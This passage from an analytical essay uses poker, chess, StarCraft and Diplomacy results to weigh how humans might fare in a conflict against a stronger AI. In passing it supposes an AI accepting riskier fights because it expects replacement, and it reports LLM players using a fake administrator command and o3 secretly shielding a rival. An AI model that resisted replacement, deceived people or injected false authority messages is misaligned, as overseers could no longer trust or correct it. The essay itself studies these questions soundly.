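An obvious remedy for slowness is to let the language model plan and leave the quick work to a simpler program. *JEV-Star* (2026) pairs GPT-6 with a fast controller. The pair won all four of its completed games against non-cheating opponents, including two against Elite, while the controller alone reached the 20-minute limit without winning. Execution was equally fast in both cases, so the planner seems to have made the difference. This comes close to the shared-controller test described above. But the sample is tiny, and a program with an even chance against Elite would win both games a quarter of the time.

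### What a speed advantage is worth

The fairness of AlphaStar's exhibition games matters for judging whether it understood StarCraft better than MaNa did. It matters less for predicting who would win a real conflict, where no referee limits how fast the other side may act, and an AI's victory would count even if it won only because it could direct a thousand machines at once.

Whether the advantage is in speed or judgement affects what the losing side can do about it. Speed matters most when a contest requires many quick decisions and nobody can pause it. If the slower side can delay the contest, or settle the important questions before it begins, much of the speed advantage disappears, though better judgement would still count. Odds chess is a milder example, since people do much better against Leela with an hour on the clock than with three minutes.

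The slower side can also hand over the fast work, as GPT-6 did. *Adaptive Command* (2025) applies the same division to human players. The player gives instructions, a language model turns them into changes of strategy, and a conventional program controls the units. This helps only if the player's plans are good enough, because the program controlling the units can't supply them.

AlphaStar's ten wins in ten games therefore show that sound strategy combined with superhuman unit control can dominate professionals in a game where battles depend on unit control. They do not establish the broader claim that AI out-thinks humans at war games. Under tighter limits, AlphaStar lost 29 of its 90 ladder games. Its opponents there were matched to its strength, so it was likely to lose some games, but several of the people who beat it were ranked below the professionals it had defeated in December.

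## Poker: small edges, chance and the number of hands

Ten hands of poker are very weak evidence of who plays better, because so much depends on the cards. Even a far better player needs thousands of hands to be fairly sure of finishing ahead. By contrast, a player who loses ten games of StarCraft in a row has almost certainly faced a better opponent.

### The game and its unit

Researchers have mostly studied heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. One player makes a forced bet called the small blind, the other makes one twice that size called the big blind, and they swap roles every hand. Each player receives two private cards. Five public cards follow in three stages, with a round of betting before the first stage and after each one. A player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their remaining chips. If nobody folds, the player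 with the best five-card hand from their private cards and the public cards wins the pot.

The usual measure of success is thousandths of a big blind won per hand, or mbb. Professionals consider 50 mbb a good margin, which is an average of $5 a hand if the big blind is $100. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb, the average of the two blinds.

An ordinary chess search fails in poker because the value of an action depends on how often the player takes it. If a player bets only with the best hand, opponents will always fold. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. A program that looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent picks each sign a third of the time will rate all three signs as equal. It may then play rock every time and lose to an opponent who plays paper.

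Poker programs use a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, and after each hand it calculates how much better it would have done with the actions it didn't choose. It adds up these differences, called regrets, and takes actions with high regret more often. In two-player poker, its average strategy gradually approaches equilibrium play, which doesn't lose to any opponent on average.

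### DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's edge (mbb) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | under 25 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 heads-up specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | about 40 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 5 professionals at a table of six | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | 1 professional against five copies | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |

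DeepStack works out a new strategy at every decision. It tracks how likely it is to hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand the opponent might have. It looks about four actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of later play.

According to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), the professionals lost about two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand. But only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play. Those 11 lost 394 mbb on average, and the best of them lost 70, which could have been bad luck. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm also object that these players didn't specialise in the two-player game.

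The DeepStack team used a method called AIVAT to reduce the effect of luck. If two players have each bet 200 big blinds with one card to come, and the program will win 80 per cent of the time, it gains 120 big blinds on average from this position. A win of 200 therefore includes 80 of good luck, and a loss of 200 includes 320 of bad luck. AIVAT subtracts the estimated luck from the result. It also corrects for luck in the program's own random choices, which is possible because the program's strategy is known. The corrections average out to zero, so they don't favour either side. In the DeepStack match they cut the standard deviation by 85 per cent, which made 3,000 hands as informative as about 130,000 uncorrected ones.

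Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance, then calculated a more detailed one during play for the later rounds of each hand. It played Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou for 20 days at a casino in Pittsburgh, and the four players shared $200,000 in prize money. Libratus beat each of them. It finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

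The professionals' basic plan was to look for weaknesses, according to Communications of the ACM. The strategy Libratus had computed in advance covered only certain bet sizes in the early rounds, and the program rounded other bets to the nearest size covered. Each night it picked about three sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any already covered, and computed proper responses to them. The professionals were therefore helping the program find where its strategy needed work. Libratus didn't try to exploit their mistakes, and the repairs would have worked equally well against anyone else.

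Pluribus plays at a table of six, where equilibrium play no longer guarantees that a player won't lose. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on one server, at a cost of about $144. The thirteen professionals who took turns at the table had each won more than a million dollars at poker.

The evidence for Pluribus is weaker than for the other two. Its edge of 48 mbb is slightly less than two standard errors above zero. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test for a Pluribus advantage; a two-sided test would give about 0.055. Pluribus also won in the second experiment, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The researchers couldn't rank the human players because AIVAT can't be used without knowing a player's strategy, and the effect of luck was too large without AIVAT.

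### How many hands an edge needs

Suppose a player wins m big blinds per hand on average, and single results vary around this average with a standard deviation of s. After n hands, the expected profit is n × m, while the standard deviation of the total is s × √n. The chance of being ahead is then roughly:

Φ(m√n / s)

The normal distribution function Φ(x) gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than x standard deviations above its mean. Expected profit grows in proportion to the number of hands, n, while the typical swings from luck grow only in proportion to √n, so with enough hands even a small edge outweighs luck.

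For Libratus, m is 0.147. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002 for the match, which implies an s of about 14 big blinds if the hands were independent. DeepStack's uncorrected results imply an s of around 25. The table uses s values of 15 and 25, and adds a column for an edge of 50 mbb, which is a good margin between professionals.

| Hands | Edge 147 mbb, s = 15 | Edge 147 mbb, s = 25 | Edge 50 mbb, s = 15 |
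|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 84% | 72% | 63% |
| 120,000 | 99.97% | 98% | 88% |

A player with half the edge needs four times as many hands for the same chance of being ahead. This is why a 2015 match remained in dispute. A team of professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb per hand over 80,000 hands, but the result was not statistically significant. If s is 15, a player with a true edge of that size would finish behind about 4 per cent of the time.

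In chess, a player rated 800 points above an opponent has an expected score of 99 per cent in one game. Libratus would need to play about 56,000 hands of poker to have a 99 per cent chance of being ahead of its human opponents. Its chance of being ahead after 100 hands corresponds to a chess rating gap of only 27 points. The equivalent gap is about 280 points after 10,000 hands and nearly 1,400 after 120,000.

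Libratus is equally good in all three cases. Its dominance is statistical over an evening's play and decisive over the whole 20-day match. A single game of chess or Go is more like a long match, because each player makes dozens of decisions and small advantages add up, with no luck of the cards to cancel them.

### Poker since 2019

Specialised programs have continued to improve. In 2022 GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates equilibrium play, beat Slumbot, the last winner of the annual computer poker competition, by 194 mbb over 150,000 hands. Its developers now use it to test language models. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against it and corrected the results with AIVAT. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mbb, about twice as much as an agent that always folded. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 160 mbb with a standard error of 30, but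 it still misread its own cards in about 2 per cent of hands, mostly by confusing suited and unsuited cards.

Two of the losing models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were more than 1,000 big blinds ahead after their 5,000 hands, although the AIVAT-corrected results had them losing 178 and 204 mbb per hand. With a standard deviation of 15 big blinds per hand, players that much weaker would still finish ahead about 20 and 17 per cent of the time. AIVAT gives researchers a better estimate of who is stronger, but it doesn't change the actual winnings.

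Expert advice helps language models considerably. In *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), a conventional program identifies the kind of situation the model is in and supplies the relevant rules, written by experienced players. This cut GPT-5.5's losses against GTO Wizard AI from 132 to 57 mbb, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80. The best results in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin et al., 2026) came from letting a model consult a program that computes equilibrium play.

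These scores may overstate the models' skill. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so a model that plays predictably may lose less to it than to someone who noticed the pattern. Older programs had similar weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues calculated that an opponent who knew the strategy of Slumbot's 2016 version could win at least 4,020 mbb from it, more than five times what a player loses by always folding. They found no weakness in DeepStack using the same test.

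Many comparisons between language models use too few hands to rank them. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026) reports 100 hands per model against Slumbot, in which the small model Qwen3-4B won 1.5 big blinds per hand and GPT-5 lost 0.7. Chance alone would often produce a difference that large. In a 2025 cash tournament, nine models started with $100,000 each. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes the winner, o3, as the most consistent player. But SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* puts o3's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only $3,050 after 3,799 hands. If the big blind was $20 and luck affected results as much as in Libratus's match, one standard deviation over that many hands would be about $18,000. Luck is a much less likely explanation for Llama 4's loss of its entire $100,000.

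### Gambler's ruin

In the DeepStack and Libratus matches, both players started every hand with a fresh stack of 200 big blinds, so neither could go broke. When money is limited, a better player can lose all of it before the edge shows in the results, a problem known as gambler's ruin.

Suppose the better player wins each round with probability 0.55, the loser of each round pays the winner one unit, and both start with k units and play until one has everything. Swapping the wins and losses in any sequence of rounds that wins the better player the contest gives a sequence in which that player goes broke. The first sequence has k more wins than losses, so it is (0.55/0.45)^k times as likely as the second. The better player's odds of winning the contest are therefore (0.55/0.45)^k to 1.

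| Units each player starts with | Better player's chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

The more units a player has, the smaller the share of their money they risk each round. The better player should therefore want small stakes, and the weaker player should want to risk everything at once. Unequal resources also matter, because even a better player who has 5 units goes broke 37 per cent of the time against an opponent who has 50.

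For poker, a similar approximation puts the better player's chance at 1/(1 + e^(−2mB/s²)), where each side has B big blinds in total. With m set to Libratus's edge and s to 15, this is about 79 per cent for 1,000 big blinds each and 98 per cent for 3,000. If the players with 1,000 doubled the blinds without adding money, each would have 500 big blinds and the better player's chance would fall to about 66 per cent.

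For a given skill gap, how reliably the stronger side wins therefore depends on how much chance affects each round, how many rounds there are, and how much each side risks per round. A conflict that one clash would settle is like the contest in which each player starts with one unit.

### Choosing when to commit

These calculations treat the size of the bets as given, but a strong player can often choose which gambles to accept. Provost and colleagues tested an agent that bet everything on every hand, which maximises the role of chance whenever the opponent calls. The agent still lost about 3,800 mbb per hand, five times what it would lose by always folding, because its opponent, GTO Wizard AI, could fold weak hands while losing little and call with strong ones.

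Calling selectively reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. If each side has a single stack and the strong player calls only when 80 per cent likely to win, the reckless player still has a 20 per cent chance of taking everything on the first call.

Waiting also costs money in poker. A pair of aces, the best starting hand, comes once in 221 hands on average. Folding the other 220 would cost about 165 big blinds, most of a 200-big-blind stack, and an observant opponent would fold when the player finally bet. Chris Ferguson, one of the two professionals who each faced five copies of Pluribus, folded more often than usual in difficult, unfamiliar situations. He lost 25 mbb per hand and Darren Elias, the other professional, lost 40, but luck could easily explain the difference.

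The objection is therefore strongest when a side loses little or nothing by waiting. That side can refuse any fight it isn't nearly certain to win, which leaves its opponent little protection from chance. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon, or a rival to overtake it, would have a reason to accept worse odds.

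## Several weaker players against a stronger one

Weaker players might benefit from outnumbering a stronger one in two ways. In a two-player game such as chess, several people can pool their judgement to choose each move. This may improve their moves, but they get no extra pieces. In a game with many players, the weaker players can ally, which combines their forces and leaves the strongest player with fewer partners.

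### Pooling judgement by voting

In the earlier model of drawn chess, a defender must find 40 drawing moves in a row, so a player who finds each one 90 per cent of the time draws only 1.5 per cent of games. If three such players vote on every move and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time and the team draws 32 per cent of games. A team of five draws 71 per cent.

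Real players don't make mistakes independently, because they tend to find the same moves difficult. Suppose everyone gets 36 of the 40 decisions right, but each player has only a 40 per cent chance of finding the right move at each of the other four. One player then draws 2.6 per cent of games, while five players voting draw only 1 per cent, because the majority is usually wrong at those four decisions.

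Discussion can do better than voting. If only one player in twenty would find a difficult move, a group of 50 has about a 92 per cent chance of including someone who does. That person can show the others the analysis, but the group has to recognise that it is right and act on it.

### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Kasparov played one game over the internet against the World Team, which anyone could join. The team played Black and voted on each of its moves, and the two sides moved on alternate days. Four players aged 14 to 19 acted as coaches, and each recommended a move.

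Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the number of voters at about 5,000, and Microsoft, the host, counted more than 58,000 different voters over the four months. Between 90 and 95 per cent of voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. Most of the respected analysis came from 10 to 20 regulars on a bulletin board. (Marko was the team's volunteer editor, so this is partly an insider's account.)

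Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the regulars to the voters. Nielsen writes in *Kasparov versus the World* that she spent a lot of time extracting the best ideas from the forum and built a network of strong players to consult. Voters followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Her choice on move 10 was a new idea that surprised Kasparov, and on move 18 the voters chose her move over the one the other three coaches recommended. Two of her moves won by less than a percentage point.

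Computers later proved that the position after 50 moves was a draw with best play. On move 51 a weaker move narrowly beat the forum's choice, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but one team member then supplied 5 per cent of the votes for another move to show that it could be done. On move 58, Krush's recommendation reached Microsoft late, and the voters chose a move that the forum already knew would lose quickly.

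But the World lost the draw on move 54, not through either of those votes. The move was a pawn advance recommended by Krush and the forum, the best-organised part of the team. Étienne Bacrot, another coach, had suggested a queen move that would have held the draw. The position was too difficult for anyone involved to understand fully. Kasparov won on move 62.

A team of mostly amateurs came within a few moves of drawing with Kasparov, the best player in the world, which hardly any of them could have done alone. It is hard to say how much of this came from pooling human judgement, because grandmasters contributed analysis, both sides used engines, and Kasparov read the forum where his opponents discussed their plans.

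Anatoly Karpov easily beat a team of internet voters in 1996. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand checkmated a World team in 24 moves, according to the game record in McShane (2024). That team also had expert advice, according to *Before Vishy Vs. The World, There Was Kasparov Vs. The World*. In 2025 Carlsen drew with a team of more than 140,000 in a version of chess with shuffled starting positions. Having many voters and some expert advice evidently doesn't guarantee a good game, but a team can sometimes compete with a much stronger individual.

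### All the grandmasters against AlphaZero

One writer on AI would bet their life savings on AlphaZero in a match against all the world's grandmasters working together, at one move a day. The writer expects AlphaZero to win 100 games before the humans win one, but nobody has tried such a match.

The bet looks fairly safe, but its outcome would reveal little about the size of the gap, because draws don't count. If the grandmasters drew 90 of every 100 games and lost the other ten, they would lose the bet, even though AlphaZero's rating lead would be only 35 points.

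We can't tell from existing games whether a team could draw that often. A day per move would help, since humans do much better against the odds programs when they have more time. Dividing up the analysis would also reduce simple oversights. But grandmasters have all studied much the same theory and would share many blind spots. The best engines are also rated about 800 points above the best human, and there is no evidence that working together would add close to that much.

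### The three-way duel

Alliances can help weaker players without improving their judgement. In a classic puzzle, A, B and C take turns shooting, in that order, until only one is alive. A hits with probability 1/3, B with probability 2/3, and C always hits. They all know these probabilities, and any of them may miss on purpose.

A does best by deliberately missing the first shot. B then shoots at C, because C would otherwise kill B on the next turn.

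- With probability 2/3, B kills C. A now has the first shot in a duel against B and survives with probability 3/7.
- With probability 1/3, B misses and C kills B. A gets one shot at C, and survives with probability 1/3.

A's total chance of surviving is 2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63. B survives only by killing C and then winning the duel with A, which has probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63. C is the best shot but has the lowest chance of surviving, because B and then A must both miss, which has probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63.

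If A shot at C first instead, A's chance would fall from 40 to 31 per cent, because after a hit B would shoot at A next. Shooting at B first would lower it further, to 26 per cent, because a hit would leave A facing C. A therefore benefits from the fight against C while B takes the risk.

This result depends on conditions that may not hold in other conflicts. The table shows what happens when they change.

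| Situation | A survives | B survives | C survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle, with A missing first | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| Everyone picks targets at random | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| A and B shoot only at each other until one dies, and C waits | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| C shoots first | 33% | 0% | 67% |

The weaker players must know who is strongest and be able to aim at that person. Otherwise they may as well choose targets at random, and better players are again more likely to survive. They must also agree on who the main threat is. If A and B each fear the other most, C can wait until one kills the other and then shoot the survivor. Finally, they need time to act before the strongest player does.

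### Why Diplomacy players need allies

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They compete for supply centres, regions that let them maintain armies and fleets, and a player wins by controlling a majority of them. Each turn, the players negotiate privately and then submit their orders at the same time, without having to keep any promises they made.

Diplomacy has no dice. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* explains that each unit has a strength of 1 and gains 1 for each neighbouring unit that supports it. An unsupported unit that attacks another unsupported unit fails, but with one supporter it wins by 2 to 1. The supporter can belong to another player.

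The seven powers start with roughly equal forces, so a player without allies can rarely outnumber a neighbour who defends properly, and two neighbours working together can easily overwhelm that player. A single player can still finish with a majority, but only with other players' help, or at least their neutrality. Good players therefore form alliances early, and they often break them later.

This makes training a program by self-play much less reliable. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a self-play program was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several humans. It had learned habits that potential human allies did not expect. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that Pluribus avoided this problem because poker gives players few chances to cooperate.

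Players can ally even when they can't talk. In Gunboat Diplomacy, which forbids messages, they have to infer each other's intentions from moves. Dharna and colleagues quote an expert player who says that Diplodocus, Meta's program for this version, "really pushed the skill ceiling".

### How Cicero combined planning with negotiation

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, with messages in ordinary English. It has a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages. The language model learned from about 13 million messages in more than 40,000 human games.

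The planner predicts what each player will do from two things: what people usually do in such a position after such a conversation, and what would benefit that player. The core of the method sets the probability of an action in proportion to:

human frequency × e^(value/λ)

Value measures how good the action is for the player, and λ controls how closely the prediction stays to human habits. Suppose people keep a certain kind of promise 80 per cent of the time, and a player would gain 2 units of value by breaking it. The predicted chance of betrayal is 23 per cent with λ = 10 and 65 per cent with λ = 1. Cicero can therefore allow for betrayal without judging whether a particular message is a lie.

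Cicero then picks a good move for itself and a plausible move for the other player that would help Cicero. The language model writes a message that fits this plan. For example, if the plan is to take Bulgaria with Italy's help, Cicero might ask Italy for support there. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much to an enemy. Cicero updates the plan whenever it sends or receives a message. However, it accounts only for how its messages affect the current turn, not its relationships over the whole game.

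Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, more than double the 12.4 per cent average of its 82 opponents.

An equal share among seven players would be 14.3 per cent, so this is a clear advantage, but far smaller than the one chess engines have over humans. In a two-player game, a ratio of 25.8 to 12.4 would correspond to a rating gap of about 127 points. Blitz Diplomacy also has too few turns for long-term relationships to matter as much as they do in slower games.

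Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing a program and couldn't see each other's usernames, so they could not recognise an especially strong player from its earlier results and ally against it from the start. The league therefore shows that Cicero could cooperate well enough to pass as a good human player, but not how it would have done against people trying to stop it in particular.

### Games in which the humans knew

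Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, told the human players that at least one opponent was a program. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had had the same chance of winning, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more only about 1 per cent of the time. The result is still good evidence that Cicero was stronger than the human players.

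Most of Cicero's strength seems to have come from tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating and took the corresponding plans from Cicero. They counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the other player switched to the suggested move. Humans succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other humans, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero.

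In another test, seven copies of Cicero played each other. Three could send messages and four were silent. The most useful kind of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, an effect that could easily be zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, so this test may underestimate what good negotiation could achieve among people.

The human players also distrusted Cicero more than its behaviour justified. They thought 14.4 per cent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other humans, although Cicero broke its promises less often than people did. By the end of a game, the players could identify the program fairly reliably.

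Recognising Cicero was not enough to stop it. But these games were a poor test of a human coalition, because each had only two to four humans and Cicero played the other seats. Even if all the humans had allied, they would usually have been outnumbered. A better test would put one openly identified program against six experienced humans.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had various models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model. Larger models generally did better.

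Their results give some direct evidence that players turn against a leader. After each round of negotiation, the players rated each other on a scale from enemy to ally. A player's ratings usually got worse as its army grew, but the others continued to like OpenAI's o3 when its army was large.

Good relations with its allies may also have lowered o3's score. With messages allowed, o3 scored only slightly better than Kimi-K2, but without messages it was clearly ahead. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 tended not to take territory from its allies. With only 20 games per model, the difference between the two settings could be partly chance.

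Another experiment tested whether a player could break up a coalition by talking. Every other power started with Turkey as its enemy, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change this. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator shifted allegiances more than twice as far as the best of these methods, though it persuaded about the same number of powers. Copies of Mistral-Small, a small model, played all the targets. Most people would presumably ignore such a command.

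The clearest example of a split coalition comes from one of the public games in 2025, described in Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Germany, looked likely to win. o3 organised a coalition to stop Germany but secretly protected it from elimination, and then won the game itself. The other players had correctly identified Germany as the leader but didn't notice that o3 was about to overtake it.

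A strong language model doesn't automatically play Diplomacy well. In a sample game from *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.4 spread its units over three fronts and stayed at five supply centres for 13 phases. A system that reuses learned skills kept one fleet supporting another and grew steadily to six. This is a single comparison chosen to illustrate that system's advantages, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5.4 usually plays.

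### When a coalition can restrain a leader

A coalition has its best chance when everyone can see who is ahead. Diplomacy players can count supply centres, so a player with twelve will attract more opposition than one with five. But skill isn't visible on the board, so a much stronger player can keep an average-sized army and look harmless until it can win quickly.

Even when everyone knows who is leading, each member of a coalition would prefer the others to do the fighting, as A does in the three-way duel. The leader can exploit this by offering one of them a separate peace. Superior tactics may not be enough against all six opponents together, but if two defect, the leader may have to fight only four.

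*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a version of Diplomacy based on China's Warring States period, with seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 as the players. Historically, the other states repeatedly allied against Qin, the strongest. Qin made separate deals with some of them, and between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six, one after another.

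## Teams of humans and programs

People facing a stronger program can also use a program of their own. Kasparov tried playing with a program's help in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. In a match in León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov, another of the world's best players, both consulted an engine during the games. Kasparov called this advanced chess. *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of such events, gives the score as 3–3.

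Freestyle chess went further and let anyone enter with any help, including several computers and other people. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) describes the first large event, which ended in June 2005. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with US ratings of 1685 and 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four engines. They won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had a colleague rated above 2600 and computers of his own. Some of the grandmasters in the event were about 1,000 points stronger than the amateurs. Without computers, the amateurs would be expected to score about one point in 300 games against such players, according to the Elo formula.

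Entries running on Hydra, the supercomputer that decisively beat Michael Adams that same month, didn't reach the final either. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010; reprinted in *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition*, 2010), Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at making their engines look deeply into the right positions. He concluded, "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He also ranked this combination above a strong human with a machine and a worse process. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he said he was sure the rule held in all fields where humans and machines work together.

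One tournament can't support a rule that broad. If two teams are equally strong and draw half their games, each has a 36 per cent chance of winning a four-game match. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the amateurs had to get through a qualifier and several strong opponents. But nobody tested the same players on the same computers with different methods, so the event doesn't show how much the method contributed.

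### Later freestyle events

The organisers held eight of these tournaments between 2005 and 2008. A team called Zor_champ, using Hydra's hardware, won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Nickel (2014) writes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that the teams did better than unaided engines over this period, although the engines drew many games, especially with White.

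Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of the moves instead of the results. Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to check 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's first choice. But when he ranked performances by average error size, the engines did slightly better. Many of the best engine performances came from matches with more thinking time than the freestyle events allowed, so this comparison doesn't show which was stronger.

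The best direct test came in 2014, when 30 participants played for $20,000 at 90 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. In each round, a participant could either choose the moves with an engine's help or let an engine play alone. Nickel, who directed the tournament, gives the results between the two groups after 18 of the 29 rounds:

| Engine playing alone | Games | Teams' wins | Draws | Teams' losses | Teams' score |
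|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic, a private engine | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| All | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 56% |

The teams' 53.5–42.5 total corresponds to a lead of 40 rating points, or about 31 after correcting for their having White in 54 of the 96 games. Even with White split evenly, two equally strong sides would produce a result at least this favourable to the teams in about 5 per cent of such samples. So the teams were probably a little stronger on average, but not against Cryptic, which ran on unusually powerful computers. They had White in 20 of their 24 wins, and Nickel infers that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting good openings.

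By 2017 the teams' lead had disappeared. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, a set of posts by a participant, Ozymandias, about another event with $20,000 in prizes, includes a table covering 20 rounds. Two engine entries, Zor and Soloman, led with 11.5 points, and the best teams had 11. Most of the leading players drew at least 85 per cent of their games.

Half a point over 20 games is no evidence that the engines had become stronger than the teams. The table is also unofficial. Ozymandias found errors in the records of who had played with an engine's help and who had let an engine play alone, and he changed some results that he considered accidental. Most were mouse slips, which happen only to people who enter moves by hand, so his changes probably helped the teams. The safest conclusion is that engines playing alone had caught up with the teams by 2017, though their owners still chose the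 hardware and prepared the opening moves.

### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. Its world championship is therefore a continuing test of what people can add to engines when they have almost unlimited time. The figures for the first 32 finals come from CCLA, the American correspondence chess league. Those for the last two come from two ICCF reports, both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025; Tani, 2026).

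| Final | Years | Draws | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–53 | 22 of 85 | 26% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 74 of 136 | 54% |
| 24th | 2009–12 | 101 of 136 | 74% |
| 30th | 2017–19 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–22 | 121 of 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–22 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 126 of 136 | 93% |
| 34th | 2024– | about 57 of 57 so far | 100% |

Even these figures exaggerate how often anyone wins. In the 33rd final, all ten wins followed the sudden death of one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov. Ten others drew every game except the one against him, and they shared the title. In the 34th, 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn. (Games that end early may be more likely to be draws, so this final could still produce a winner.)

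In the 32nd final, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that he seems to have forfeited nearly all of them, often from satisfactory positions. Jon Edwards, who took the title on tiebreak with two wins and 14 draws, won one of those 13 games. His other win came when an opponent made a clerical error entering a move.

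Edwards still thinks the human matters. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) gives an example from a game he began in 2017 against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards played a bishop move that engines rejected even after days of analysis, because it appeared to lose a piece. When he started an engine from the position four moves later, it found that White was winning. He knew where to look because he had written a book on the bishop sacrifice that made the idea work.

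Edwards (2023) was less hopeful in a second article that year, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, which says that engines with neural networks have removed most such chances. Humans' main remaining hope may be to exploit small advantages through very long manoeuvres in positions where the pawns are locked. Edwards tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov and spent 37 moves inducing a single pawn advance. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw, so Edwards changed his plan. The game was drawn on move 119.

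The draws don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. If chess is a draw with best play, two teams that never make a losing mistake will draw, however much work went into avoiding mistakes. Edwards says that people who expect to draw against correspondence players by running Stockfish on a laptop are fantasising, and challenges them to prove it. Entering a few unaided engines in a strong tournament would be a good test. If they also drew every game, the human work would have no visible effect on the results.

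Powerful hardware may matter more than the human. Edwards blames the Russian team's poor result in a correspondence olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut its players off from fast computers. But three of the ten champions of the 33rd final were Russian, so slower computers, if they had them, didn't stop them from drawing.

*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98 per cent of games in many correspondence tournaments end in draws. Organisers are now looking for other ways to separate the players. A trial tournament that began in November 2025 awards five points for a win and divides four points between the players for a draw, 3–1 if one side finishes with more material and 2–2 otherwise. This may produce a clear winner, but it rewards players for having more material in games they did not win.

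### When a partner helps

Suppose a program makes a series of decisions and a human overrides it in a share r of them. The other decisions stay the same, so the change in the team's accuracy is:

gain = r × (h − p)

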